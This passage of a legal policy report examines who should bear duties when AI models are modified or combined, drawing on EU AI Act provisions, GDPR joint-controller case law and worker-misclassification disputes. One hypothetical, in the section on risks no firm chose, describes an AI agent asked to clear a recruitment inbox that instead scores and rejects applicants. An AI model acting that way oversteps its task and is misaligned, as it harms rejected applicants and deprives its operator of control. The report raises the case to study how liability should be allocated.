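One option is to regulate downstream developers directly. They might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version, restore safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the upstream developer, and well-meaning modifiers would know their legal duties. Aviation works roughly this way. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft.

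But there are far more modifiers of AI models than of airliners. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small firms would struggle most with compliance costs, and some might ignore the rules. A regulator could not monitor every modifier. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to recognise a new risk. Aircraft modifiers start from a design that a regulator has certified, but most AI models have no such certification.

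A second option is to make upstream developers manage the risks of later modification. They could test how others might change a model, vet customers, monitor or limit fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin for improvements others will make. EU law already makes sellers of some chemicals that can be turned into explosives check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. This approach keeps the number of regulated firms small and builds on what several AI developers say they already do.

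If only the upstream developer carries the duty, the regulator may have no power over the firm that made the dangerous change. Upstream developers cannot foresee every modification, and a developer that answers for all of them may forbid harmless ones or store its customers' conversations for long periods. Schnurr adds that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor every use of its system, while the EU AI Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

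The remaining option is to pass no new rules on modification and instead clarify tort law or publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it costs nothing where no harm occurs. But victims would struggle to prove that a developer was careless, or that its carelessness caused their injury, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Guidance is quick to issue, and courts might use it to decide what counts as reasonable care, but modifiers who intend harm will not follow it.

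Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. Once a government regulates upstream developers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. It should also monitor actual harms, and regulate some downstream developers if these measures are not enough. This order is reasonable given how little harm the researchers could document, but it relies on someone checking whether a model involved in an incident had been modified.

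### Which modifiers to cover

They want any criterion for covering modifiers to track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many firms. They compare five kinds of criteria. Here is an example of each, with invented figures where they leave a blank.

| What the criterion concerns | Example | Main weakness | Birch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modifier | More than 250 employees | Poor guide to risk | Outside, if Birch is small |
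| The modification | More than 10% of the original compute | Misses cheap changes to safeguards, and firms can stop just below the line | Outside, at 0.17% |
| The modified model | The original safety case no longer holds | Nobody can tell until the work is done | Depends on testing |
| The original model | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Ignores what the modifier did | Inside |
| The upstream developer | Has no means of monitoring modifications | May seem to penalise open models | Inside |

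A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. The third criterion is closest to the real concern, but it requires evaluating every modified model to find out which ones the law covers.

No criterion in the table does well in every respect, so Williams and colleagues sketch a combination. It would cover a modifier only if the law already regulated the original model. The modifier would then have duties if it had knowingly and significantly changed the safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe the modification could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, much better performance at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. Covered modifiers would register, then show that they had either not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or dealt with it.

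The suggested starting point for compute is high, such as 10% of the threshold that brings the original model under the law. If that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the starting point would be 10^25, and Birch used a twentieth of that. Birch would therefore probably be covered only if it knew it had weakened the safeguards or had some other warning.

This is better than compute alone, because it would cover someone who deliberately strips out safeguards on a small budget. It deals less well with accidents, because Birch might weaken the safeguards unknowingly and, if it never tests the result, may have no reason to suspect a problem. This gives firms an incentive not to test, as capability triggers do. Requiring a short standard test before anyone publishes a modified version of a regulated model would reduce the problem, but it would also apply to many hobbyists and researchers who pose no danger.

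### What a firm that publishes weights can still do

Most upstream controls depend on access. Alder could watch for dangerous fine-tuning on its own servers and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the upstream duties they list would be impractical for open models. But they point out that Birch, which has the weights, may be better able to find and fix a problem than a firm that fine-tunes through an online service.

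An open-weight developer's duties therefore have to apply mainly before release. Alder can test modified versions of its model, including versions with weakened safeguards. If these can do serious harm, Alder would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or withhold the weights, because a warning or licence term may guide Cedar but will not stop a criminal.

Open weights benefit researchers and small companies that pay Alder nothing. Withholding the weights to avoid the accident would take those benefits away, even if Alder itself lost little. If Alder had to pay for every harm that any later version caused, while receiving little of the benefit, it would probably stop publishing weights even when publication did more good than harm.

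This is a good reason not to make Alder answer for a biased hiring tool that Cedar and Dale built years later. It is a weaker reason for mass-casualty risks. An anonymous modifier may be impossible to find and could never pay for the damage, so the decision to publish may be the last point at which the law can regulate anyone able to prevent the harm. The EU's open-source exemption roughly follows this division, since it does not cover models with systemic risk.

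After release, Alder can still receive incident reports, warn users about flaws and publish a corrected version, though it cannot make anyone switch. EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied them and whom they supplied. With Alder's model, only the supplier can be traced, because Cedar can record that it started from the model but Alder cannot list everyone who has a copy.

### Joint responsibility in data protection law

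European data protection law treats several firms as joint controllers if they in fact decide together why and how to process personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) worked out much of what "joint" means in two cases about Facebook.

The first case concerned Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company with a page on Facebook. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous visitor statistics, on terms the company could not negotiate. In 2011 a German regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about the data collection. The company replied that the regulator should pursue Facebook instead. The Court held that both were controllers, because the company had helped determine what data Facebook processed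 and for what purpose by choosing settings such as its target audience.

Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, because this would not have happened without the button. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The German court had worried that a shop could not inform visitors about processing it knew nothing about, so requiring it to do so would in effect ban such buttons. The CJEU required the shop to inform visitors and obtain their consent only for the stages it helped to determine.

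The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* build on these cases. Firms can be joint controllers without making a common decision if their separate decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both. A shared commercial benefit is not enough. Joint controllers must agree who does what, but regulators can disregard that agreement, and people can exercise their rights against either firm.

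Because responsibility was joint, Wirtschaftsakademie could not avoid its duties by pointing to Facebook, and visitors did not have to work out which company was in charge before making a request. A similar rule for AI would let a rejected applicant ask Dale for an explanation, even if Dale needed Cedar's help to provide it.

Dividing responsibility by stage works less well for defects in models. A court could separate the stages at which the shop and Facebook handled the data, but a flaw from Alder's training stays in the model through Birch's fine-tuning and Dale's use. If each firm answered only for the stage it controlled, Dale would answer for a ranking whose main fault it could neither see nor repair. An AI law that took this approach would also have to make Alder answer for foreseeable effects at later stages.

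### The disputes that joint responsibility created

A firm can be a joint controller without access to the data or any power over its partner's terms. The law firm Kingsley Napley doubted that the required agreement would add much protection in a situation like the fan page case, since Facebook would probably write it. It also questioned how much the Court's statement that joint responsibility need not be equal would reassure a small firm, since people may exercise their rights against either controller.

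Courts still disagree about who counts as a joint controller. In 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, ordered the government's press office to stop running its Facebook page. The Cologne Administrative Court annulled that order in July 2025 (BfDI, *Judgment issued in fan pages case*, 2025). According to MLex's *German government press office can continue using Facebook Fan Page, court rules* (2025), the court held that Facebook's owner, Meta, alone had to obtain consent for cookies and that the government did not share responsibility for the processing. That is hard to reconcile with a 2018 ruling that someone who runs such a page is jointly responsible. The BfDI announced an appeal in August 2025 (*Fan page proceedings go into the next round*, 2025).

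Courts can also expand the duties attached to a functional role without new legislation. In December 2025 the CJEU ruled in a case about Russmedia, an online marketplace operator, and the use of a person's image without consent. The ruling, summarised in the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), makes a marketplace responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* regards the ruling as combining established principles but having large consequences for platforms. Woods (2025), a law professor, records disagreement about how far it extends to other situations.

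For AI, the obvious drawback of this flexibility is uncertainty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a website that merely hosts a model is not the model's provider, so the site's operator can plan on that basis. If the duty instead depended on who had a decisive influence on the model's distribution, the operator might learn whether it was responsible only after years of litigation.

### The contractor's share

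Data protection law is more settled on firms that work on instructions. Under the Board's guidelines, only the controller may decide the "essential means", which include which data to process, about whom, for how long and who may see them. A contractor may choose practical matters such as software. A payroll company that pays staff as an employer directs is therefore a processor, even if it picks its own software, while an accounting firm that decides for itself what data an audit needs is a controller.

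By analogy, Cedar should carry the main duty for the fine-tuned model because it set the purpose and decided to publish. Williams and colleagues consider a similar approach, which would place responsibility on whoever holds economic authority over development or deployment rather than on the company that carries out the work. Birch cannot stop Cedar from publishing, so holding Birch responsible for the release would make little sense.

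But the line between essential and practical choices is less reliable in AI. Cedar may leave the selection of training examples to Birch as a technical detail, and that selection may weaken the safeguards. Birch can find this out most easily, so it should have to test its work and report the results to Cedar, which should then have to consider them before release. The GDPR also gives processors some duties of their own, and regulators can fine them for breaches. If Birch kept a copy of the model and sold it to someone else, it would be acting for its own purposes and should carry the full duty for that sale.

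### Risks that no firm chose

Some risks appear only when systems work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital with software from four vendors. The first system scores patients' risk before surgery. Its scores influence the anaesthetic doses that a second system recommends and the alarm thresholds of a third, which monitors patients after surgery. A fourth uses the monitoring system's output to allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The change follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. Yet the scores may now fall outside the range for which the other vendors validated their products, and the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the monitoring system.

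The vendor that issued the update may not know how the systems are connected, and the hospital, which does know, is unaware of what the update changed, so neither can easily prevent the accident alone. A sensible rule would require the vendor to announce changes to its scores and the hospital to check the combined system, using input limits the other vendors have stated.

AI agents are a harder case because they may take on tasks that nobody chose for them. Schnurr considers a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and the ability to use other software. Once connected to a company's internal systems, it may start doing work that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Suppose Dale asks such an agent to clear a recruitment inbox, and the agent scores the applicants and rejects the lowest. Article 25 would make Dale the provider only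 if Dale had given the system this purpose, which is doubtful. Schnurr thinks the rule fits these cases poorly and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it.

Data protection law's treatment of employees offers a partial answer. In its guidelines, the Board presumes that an organisation controls the data processing its staff do as part of its activities, and expects it to prevent misuse through training and technical measures. An organisation can also be a controller without meaning to process personal data. On that approach, Dale would owe the applicants the same explanation and review as if a junior recruiter had rejected them. Dale chose which files the agent could open and whether it could send emails unsupervised, so Dale could easily have prevented the rejections.

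The comparison with employees fails on training, because Dale trains its recruiters but the provider trained the agent and knows far more about when it exceeds its instructions. The provider should therefore have to test for that behaviour, supply controls that block sensitive tasks, and keep logs that customers can read. It would be harsh to make Dale carry out a provider's full conformity assessment because the agent did something unexpected one afternoon. But if the logs show the agent ranking applicants and Dale lets it continue, Dale has chosen that purpose.

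## What do worker misclassification disputes show about tests of function?

Employment law has used tests of function for far longer than AI law has. Courts have spent decades deciding whether people who signed contracts as self-employed are really employees. Some firms have responded by complying, while others have disputed the facts, changed their working arrangements or persuaded voters to change the law.

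### Why firms prefer contractors

An American employer pays Social Security, payroll, unemployment insurance and state employment taxes for its employees, as the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) explains. A firm avoids most of these taxes when it hires an independent contractor, someone in business on their own account. Contractors are not entitled to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changing Independent Contractor Classification Rule* (2026).

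The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65% of most wages. If a courier company pays 1,000 drivers $40,000 each, treating them as contractors saves it about $3.1 million a year in those taxes, not counting any savings on insurance or overtime.

The workers and the public bear much of the cost. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a European Commission estimate that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. They also cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, or about a third of the French minimum wage. Most delivery platforms in France treat their workers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not apply to them.

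Misclassification means treating someone as a contractor when the law counts that person as an employee. Many contractors run their own businesses, like a plumber with 50 customers, who is not an employee of any of them. A firm that knowingly misclassifies a worker is evading the law, whereas one that changes the job just enough to take the worker outside the legal definition of an employee is engaging in regulatory arbitrage.

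### The right to control

For almost thirty years, California's main test came from the state Supreme Court's *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989). The court had to decide whether cucumber harvesters working under a written "sharefarmer" agreement were entitled to workers' compensation, which is insurance for injuries at work. The grower argued that the harvesters managed their own labour, shared the profit or loss from the crop and had agreed in writing that they were not employees.

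A court applying *Borello* first considers whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job, not just the result. The right counts even if the hirer rarely uses it. The court then considers secondary factors. Troutman's *California Adopts Stricter Test for Independent Contractor Status* lists nine, beginning with whether the hirer can dismiss the worker at will. Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* also lists whether the worker has a distinct occupation, whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business, and who supplies the tools and the workplace. The court weighs all of these together, and no fixed number decides the case.

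Five of the seven judges found that the harvesters were employees. The grower's failure to supervise them was weak evidence that they were not, because picking cucumbers takes little supervision. The grower also controlled the operation as a whole. The majority refused to let a business split its production into small steps and then deny that it controlled the people who carried out one of them. The harvesters' signed statement did not change the result, so relabelling the workers was not enough to avoid the test. But the test's outcome was hard to predict, since two judges considered the same facts and dissented.

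### Economic reality

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on minimum wages and overtime, has a broader test called economic reality. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that a worker is an employee if they depend economically on an employer for work, and a contractor if they are in business for themselves. Under the 2024 version of the regulation in the government's online code (eCFR), dependence does not focus on how much the worker earns or whether they have other income, so a driver with a second job can still be a courier company's employee.

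The U.S. Department of Labor announced a new version of its test on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 January 2027. Its two "core" factors are the degree of control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). Other factors may also help, including skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production. What the parties actually do matters more than what their contract would allow. Under *Borello*, by contrast, a right to control counts even if nobody exercises it.

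The new rule also limits what counts as control. Lockridge (2026), in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity*, explains that a trucking company can generally require drivers to follow safety rules, take drug tests and meet agreed deadlines without these requirements counting as evidence of employment. Otherwise a company could protect its drivers' contractor status by supervising safety less. An AI law could similarly discourage safety monitoring if it treated a developer's monitoring as control over its customers.

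Firms have had trouble keeping up with the federal test. Foley's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (2026), written when the Department proposed the latest rule in February, counted three changes in five years. The stricter 2024 rule replaced one adopted in January 2021, and the final rule now largely restores the 2021 approach. Taft's *Agency Update* describes how, before the final rule, the Department stopped enforcing the 2024 rule without repealing it. Congress did not change the statute's definition of employment during this time, and the Department changed only its interpretation, which does not bind state legislatures or override stricter state tests.

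### The ABC test

In *Dynamex*, the California Supreme Court adopted a much stricter test for the state's wage orders, which set minimum pay and working conditions. A worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all three of these conditions, as set out in LexPlug's *Dynamex Operations W., Inc. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty*:

- (A) the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction;
- (B) the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business;
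- (C) the worker is customarily engaged in an independently established trade, occupation or business.

The ABC test depends on a rebuttable presumption, which a court must accept until the other side disproves it. Crowell's *California Supreme Court Decision Adopts New Independent Contractor Test* (2018) says the burden of proof is now "squarely on businesses". This matters most when the evidence is incomplete. If nobody can show how a company allocates jobs, for example, a worker who has to prove control will lose, but under the ABC test the company loses. The company usually holds the records, so the presumption also gives it a reason to produce them.

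The second condition is the hardest to satisfy by rewriting a contract. A shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak can meet it, because plumbing is not the shop's business, but a clothing manufacturer that pays someone to sew dresses at home cannot, even if she chooses her own hours and owns the sewing machine.

Dynamex, a same-day courier company, treated its Californian drivers as employees until 2004, then reclassified them as contractors. According to Quimbee's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, it did so to save on labour costs. Drivers used their own vehicles and paid their own taxes and insurance, while Dynamex found the customers, set the delivery rates and dispatched the drivers. The California Supreme Court decided which test applied and whether the drivers could sue as a group, but did not decide whether they were employees.

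The Legislature then passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which extended the ABC test to unemployment insurance and most of the state's labour code, starting in January 2020.

### One delivery driver under three tests

Suppose a driver, Mara, delivers parcels for Fir, a courier company that works much as Dynamex did. She owns her van and chooses which days she works, but must tell Fir in advance. Fir finds the customers, sets the price and sends her the jobs. Either side can end the arrangement at any time. Her contract describes her as an independent contractor who may work for anyone, but she drives 45 hours a week for Fir alone.

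| Test | Facts that suggest employment | Facts that suggest contracting | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to control (*Borello*) | Fir dispatches her, can dismiss her at will, and has delivery as its regular business | Her van, her choice of days, the wording of the contract | Probably an employee |
| Economic reality (2026 rule) | Fir sets the price, and she can earn more mainly by driving longer | Her investment in the van, her choice of days | Probably an employee, but easier to dispute |
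| ABC | Delivering parcels is Fir's usual business, and she has no business of her own | None can outweigh a failed condition | Employee |

If Mara starts using three delivery apps at once and accepts whichever job pays best, her claim to be an employee under the federal test becomes much weaker. In *FLSA2019-6* (2019), the Labor Department considered an unnamed company whose app connected service providers with consumers. The providers decided when, where and how much to work, and often used competing apps to find the most profitable job. The Department concluded that they were contractors. According to the law firm Ogletree, it reasoned that they were working for the consumer rather than the company.

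*Borello* might also favour Fir after this change, but Mara would remain an employee under the ABC test because Fir is still a delivery company. To change that result, Fir would have to stop delivering parcels or convince a court that it does something else. Uber and Lyft tried the second approach in 2020, arguing that they were technology companies and that driving passengers was not their usual business. California courts rejected the argument and ordered them to comply with AB5.

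The ABC test also covers people who clearly run their own business. Suppose a newspaper buys one cartoon a month from an artist with 20 other clients. Cartoons are arguably part of the newspaper's usual business, so the artist could count as its employee, even if neither of them wants that. If a test is hard for firms to escape by rearranging their work, it will also cover some arrangements that legislators did not have in mind, and those affected will ask for exemptions.

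### When the facts override the contract

British law has an intermediate category of "worker", which includes some self-employed people and gives them the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not protection from unfair dismissal. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether Uber's drivers were workers. The statutory definition covers people who agree to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of their own business.

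Uber's documents described it as a booking agent for independent drivers who contracted directly with passengers. But the drivers had no written contract with Uber London, the local company. As Employment Cases Update's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others [2021] UKSC 5* explains, the Supreme Court therefore inferred the relationship from the parties' conduct. It found that Uber London contracted with the passengers and engaged drivers to carry out the bookings.

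The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Uber's appeal, mainly because of how much control Uber had over its drivers. Uber set the fares and the terms of work, restricted contact between drivers and passengers, and temporarily logged drivers off if they turned down too many trips. It also used passengers' ratings to decide which drivers could stay. Drivers could choose their hours, but while working they had few ways to earn more except by working longer.

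Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, also held more generally that treating a written contract as the starting point would be inconsistent with the purpose of the legislation (quoted in Littleton Chambers, 2021). That purpose is to protect workers, and the party they need protection from usually writes the contract. The European Data Protection Board similarly does not let parties negotiate who is a data controller.

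### When a firm changes the facts

Deliveroo, a food delivery company, won its case two years later in the UK Supreme Court, in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). A union had asked for the right to bargain on behalf of riders in the Camden and Kentish Town area of London. While its claim was pending, Deliveroo introduced a new contract that gave riders a very broad right to send someone else in their place.

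A substitution clause that riders never used would have been weak evidence, so the Central Arbitration Committee, which decides disputes over union recognition, looked at how the contract worked in practice. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *No collective bargaining rights for Deliveroo drivers* (2023) describes the right to appoint a substitute as "virtually unfettered". Deliveroo did not police substitutions or penalise riders for them, and Freeths' *Trade union not recognised in respect of Deliveroo workers* adds that a rider could appoint one before or after accepting a delivery. The New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2023) reports the Supreme Court's view that the Committee had rigorously examined whether the contract reflected the true relationship.

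The Court held that the right to send a substitute was inconsistent with an employment relationship, so the riders could not claim collective bargaining under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to form and join trade unions. Cloisters' *A blow* makes clear that this was a claim for union recognition under the Convention, whereas Uber's drivers had claimed minimum wages and holiday pay under British statutes. The two judgments therefore don't contradict each other, and the comparison between them is imperfect.

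Even so, Deliveroo's riders show how a firm can satisfy a test of function by changing the facts. The riders' right to send a substitute was real, and those who used it had a freedom few employees have. But a rider who never sent a substitute did the same deliveries for the same company as before. Deliveroo gave up some certainty about who was carrying the food, which it may not have valued much, and in return avoided a duty to negotiate pay.

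If one fact can decide a case, a firm needs to change only that fact, so the test's resistance to arbitrage depends on how hard the change is to make. Letting riders send substitutes was fairly easy for Deliveroo, while giving up delivery, as the second ABC condition would require, would end its business. The American rule also guards against arbitrage by giving actual practice more weight than what the contract allows. A right that most riders never used would therefore count for less, although Deliveroo's tolerance of those who did use it would still help its case.

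### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other large app companies escaped California's ABC test by changing the law. They spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that about 59% of voters approved in November 2020. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular job, or stop them from working for other apps or doing other work.

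These conditions concern what companies do, so Proposition 22 also sets a test of function. But the companies that backed it could largely meet the conditions without changing their business model. The conditions omit the ABC test's requirement that the work be outside the company's usual business, which was the hardest part for these companies to satisfy.

In return, drivers got benefits including money towards health insurance for those who drive enough hours. The companies must also guarantee 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it. If the minimum wage is $16 and a driver spends ten hours logged in, six of them on jobs, the guarantee is six hours at $19.20, or $115.20, plus a payment for each mile. An employee whose waiting time counted as work would be owed at least $160 for the same ten hours, and the company would normally also have to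 cover the cost of driving.

A trial judge held in 2021 that the measure was unconstitutional, partly because the state constitution gives the Legislature power over workers' compensation. An appeal court reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure unanimously in July 2024. The judges decided only whether voters had the power to pass it, not whether the drivers would have been contractors under the ABC test.

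AB5 itself also exempted doctors, lawyers, insurance agents and several other occupations, and a 2020 amendment added many more, including a wider range of writers, musicians and translators. Most of these workers remain subject to *Borello*. Some of the exemptions correct the test where it covers too much, as with the newspaper's cartoonist, while others may reflect how well an occupation lobbied. Proposition 22, which exempted the app companies, is harder to defend as a correction, because the dispute over drivers like those at Dynamex led to the stricter test.

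### Spain's rider law and the use of subcontractors

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a rider for Glovo, a food delivery company, was an employee. The government's 2021 "rider law" presumes that delivery workers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. But Glovo kept using self-employed riders for more than three years. It changed its app to give them more freedom, for example over the rate they charged, and argued that the new arrangement was lawful.

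Labour inspectors disagreed and imposed large fines. In December 2024 Glovo announced that it would start employing its riders in Spain, just before its co-founder was due to testify in a criminal investigation into its labour practices. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

The rider law therefore eventually changed how Glovo worked, but not on its own. Deliveroo instead left Spain in 2021, and Uber Eats turned to outside fleet companies that employed the riders.

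With this kind of subcontracting, whether a rider is an employee matters less than who the employer is. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) regard it as a structural problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help.

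A presumption of employment does little to help a rider whose subcontractor admits to being the employer but has no money to pay the wages. The duty falls on a firm that may be unable to carry it out, while the platform still controls the app. An AI law could have the same problem if it reliably identified a dangerous model but let the developer move every duty to a small contractor such as Birch.

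### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has tried to extend the presumption to platform work. Directive 2024/2831 presumes that people who work through an app are employees if the platform controls their work, and the burden of proving otherwise is on the platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into effect through their own legislation.

Most EU countries missed the deadline. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Two days later, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four had missed it. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

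A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a German rider has to rely on existing German law until the government acts. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged states to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million for delays over a different directive. Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

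Even full adoption will leave differences between countries. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control and would have applied the presumption when a platform showed any two of them. Governments could not agree on the list, and under the final directive, national law and practice, read in light of EU case law, determine which facts indicate control. A fixed list would have been more predictable, but a platform could have tried to avoid the presumption by showing only one sign. The open wording makes this harder, but governments could adopt a definition of control that few platforms meet.

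The directive also gives people some rights without settling their employment status. Its rules on algorithmic management include rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, and many of these rules also protect self-employed people. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. If using an algorithm to suspend someone triggers a duty, a platform cannot avoid that duty by proving that the person is a contractor.

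### How often employers misclassify workers

American estimates of misclassification come mostly from audits, in which officials examine an employer's records and decide whether it classified its workers correctly. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that 15% of employers misclassified a total of 3.4 million workers in 1984. In 2000 the consultancy Planmatics studied unemployment insurance audits in nine states for the Labor Department and found that 10% to 30% of audited employers had misclassified at least some workers.

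The range is wide partly because states choose employers to audit in different ways. Suppose 10% of a state's employers misclassify workers. Officials who audit 100 employers at random would find about ten that do. If they instead audit 100 employers in the same state that workers have complained about, they might find 30. Audits can also miss offenders that pay in cash and keep no records.

These figures count employers, not workers, so a company with 500 correctly classified employees and one misclassified bookkeeper counts toward the 10% to 30% just as much as a company that misclassifies everyone. Both studies also predate app-based work. They are good evidence that misclassification was common under tests that weigh many factors, but they cannot show how much of it was deliberate or whether a stricter test would have reduced it.

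Simet and Bacciarelli cite the European Commission's estimate that one in five platform workers is misclassified. The estimate depends on assumptions about which workers a court would find to be employees. Under a test with open-ended factors, nobody can know the true number without deciding a great many individual cases.

### Employment after AB5

A strict test could protect workers who keep their jobs but lead firms to hire fewer people. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili et al., 2024), which uses household survey data to compare changes in Californian employment with changes in other states. In occupations that AB5 covered, self-employment fell by 10.5% on average and overall employment fell by 4.4%.

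The fall in self-employment is partly what the law was meant to achieve. When a company reclassifies a contractor as an employee, self-employment falls by one and overall employment does not change. The 4.4% fall in overall employment is therefore more worrying, because it suggests that many people lost work and did not become employees.

But AB5 took effect in January 2020, about ten weeks before California's first pandemic lockdown. Comparing California with other states removes the effects of the pandemic only if the pandemic affected the same occupations equally everywhere. That is doubtful for work such as live music, because closures differed greatly from state to state. The law's exemptions also changed during 2020, and Proposition 22 exempted many drivers at the end of the year.

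The two averages also suggest that the pandemic, rather than AB5, may have caused some of the losses. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 200 of them self-employed. A 10.5% fall in self-employment is 21 people, while a 4.4% fall in overall employment is 44, so the number of employees must have fallen by 23. On these averages, employee numbers fell in any occupation where less than about 42% of the workers were self-employed. AB5 could have caused this if, for example, a theatre that could no longer afford freelance musicians also dismissed its ushers, but the pandemic seems a more natural explanation. This calculation is only a rough check, because the averages cover different occupations.

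The study is a reason to take seriously the harm a strict test can cause, particularly to freelancers with several clients. It is much weaker evidence of how large that harm is, and it cannot show what would have happened if the Legislature had exempted more of these freelancers from the start.

### Why the tests failed

The disputes had different causes, so a remedy for one would often have done nothing about another. Deliveroo's riders lost because the legal definition of an employment relationship gave so much weight to personal service. Weak enforcement was not the cause, since a specialist body examined how they worked and three courts reviewed its decision. People who think riders deserve bargaining rights therefore have reason to fault the wording of the test, but the test worked if free substitution makes a rider genuinely independent.

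Under AB5, California's ABC test covered app-based drivers and put the burden of proof on the companies, and the state won a court order against Uber and Lyft. Voters then exempted the drivers from the test by passing Proposition 22, so neither the wording nor the enforcement was the main problem. Better drafting of AB5 could not have prevented this, except perhaps by giving fewer people a reason to vote against it.

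Glovo's delay in Spain is the clearest case of slow enforcement, because the presumption was already in force and the company had no exemption. A firm may rationally wait if it expects inspectors to come late or not at all. Fir would save about $3.1 million a year in payroll taxes by misclassifying 1,000 drivers. If it had a 1-in-20 chance of being caught each year, and the penalty covered only that year, the penalty would have to exceed $61 million to make misclassification unprofitable. Enforcement is even less likely if workers have agreed to bring claims individually in private arbitration, as many American platforms have required, because few lawyers will take a case worth a few thousand dollars.

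A firm may also obey the main part of a ruling and dispute the rest. After losing in 2021, Uber announced that it would treat its British drivers as workers but pay the minimum wage only from the moment they accepted a trip. The Supreme Court had upheld a finding that drivers were also working while logged in and ready to accept trips. Drivers who wanted pay for that waiting time had to keep fighting for it.

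In *The Hacking of Employment Law*, Alexander and Tippett (2017) argue that employers can use software to follow the law in general while breaking it at the margins, or to manage people in ways that the law did not anticipate. For example, if a timekeeping program deducts a 30-minute lunch break from every shift, an employee who works through lunch twice a week loses an hour's pay. Each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit, but across 10,000 such employees it adds up to 10,000 unpaid hours a week. The article is a legal analysis and does not measure how often employers do this. The example shows why a good definition of "employee" may not be enough, since the hour goes unpaid even though everyone agrees that the person is an employee.

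The effect of the burden of proof is the hardest to isolate. *Dynamex* shifted the burden to the company and narrowed the definition of a contractor in the same decision, so we cannot tell from later changes in California which mattered more. In Mara's case, the burden would make little difference under the second condition, because nobody disputes that Fir delivers parcels. It would matter far more for control, where the evidence is in software that Fir owns and Mara cannot inspect. A presumption therefore helps most when only the firm can see the deciding fact. Similarly, only an AI developer can see many of the facts about how it trains its models.

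## What does financial regulation show about regulating activities and entities?

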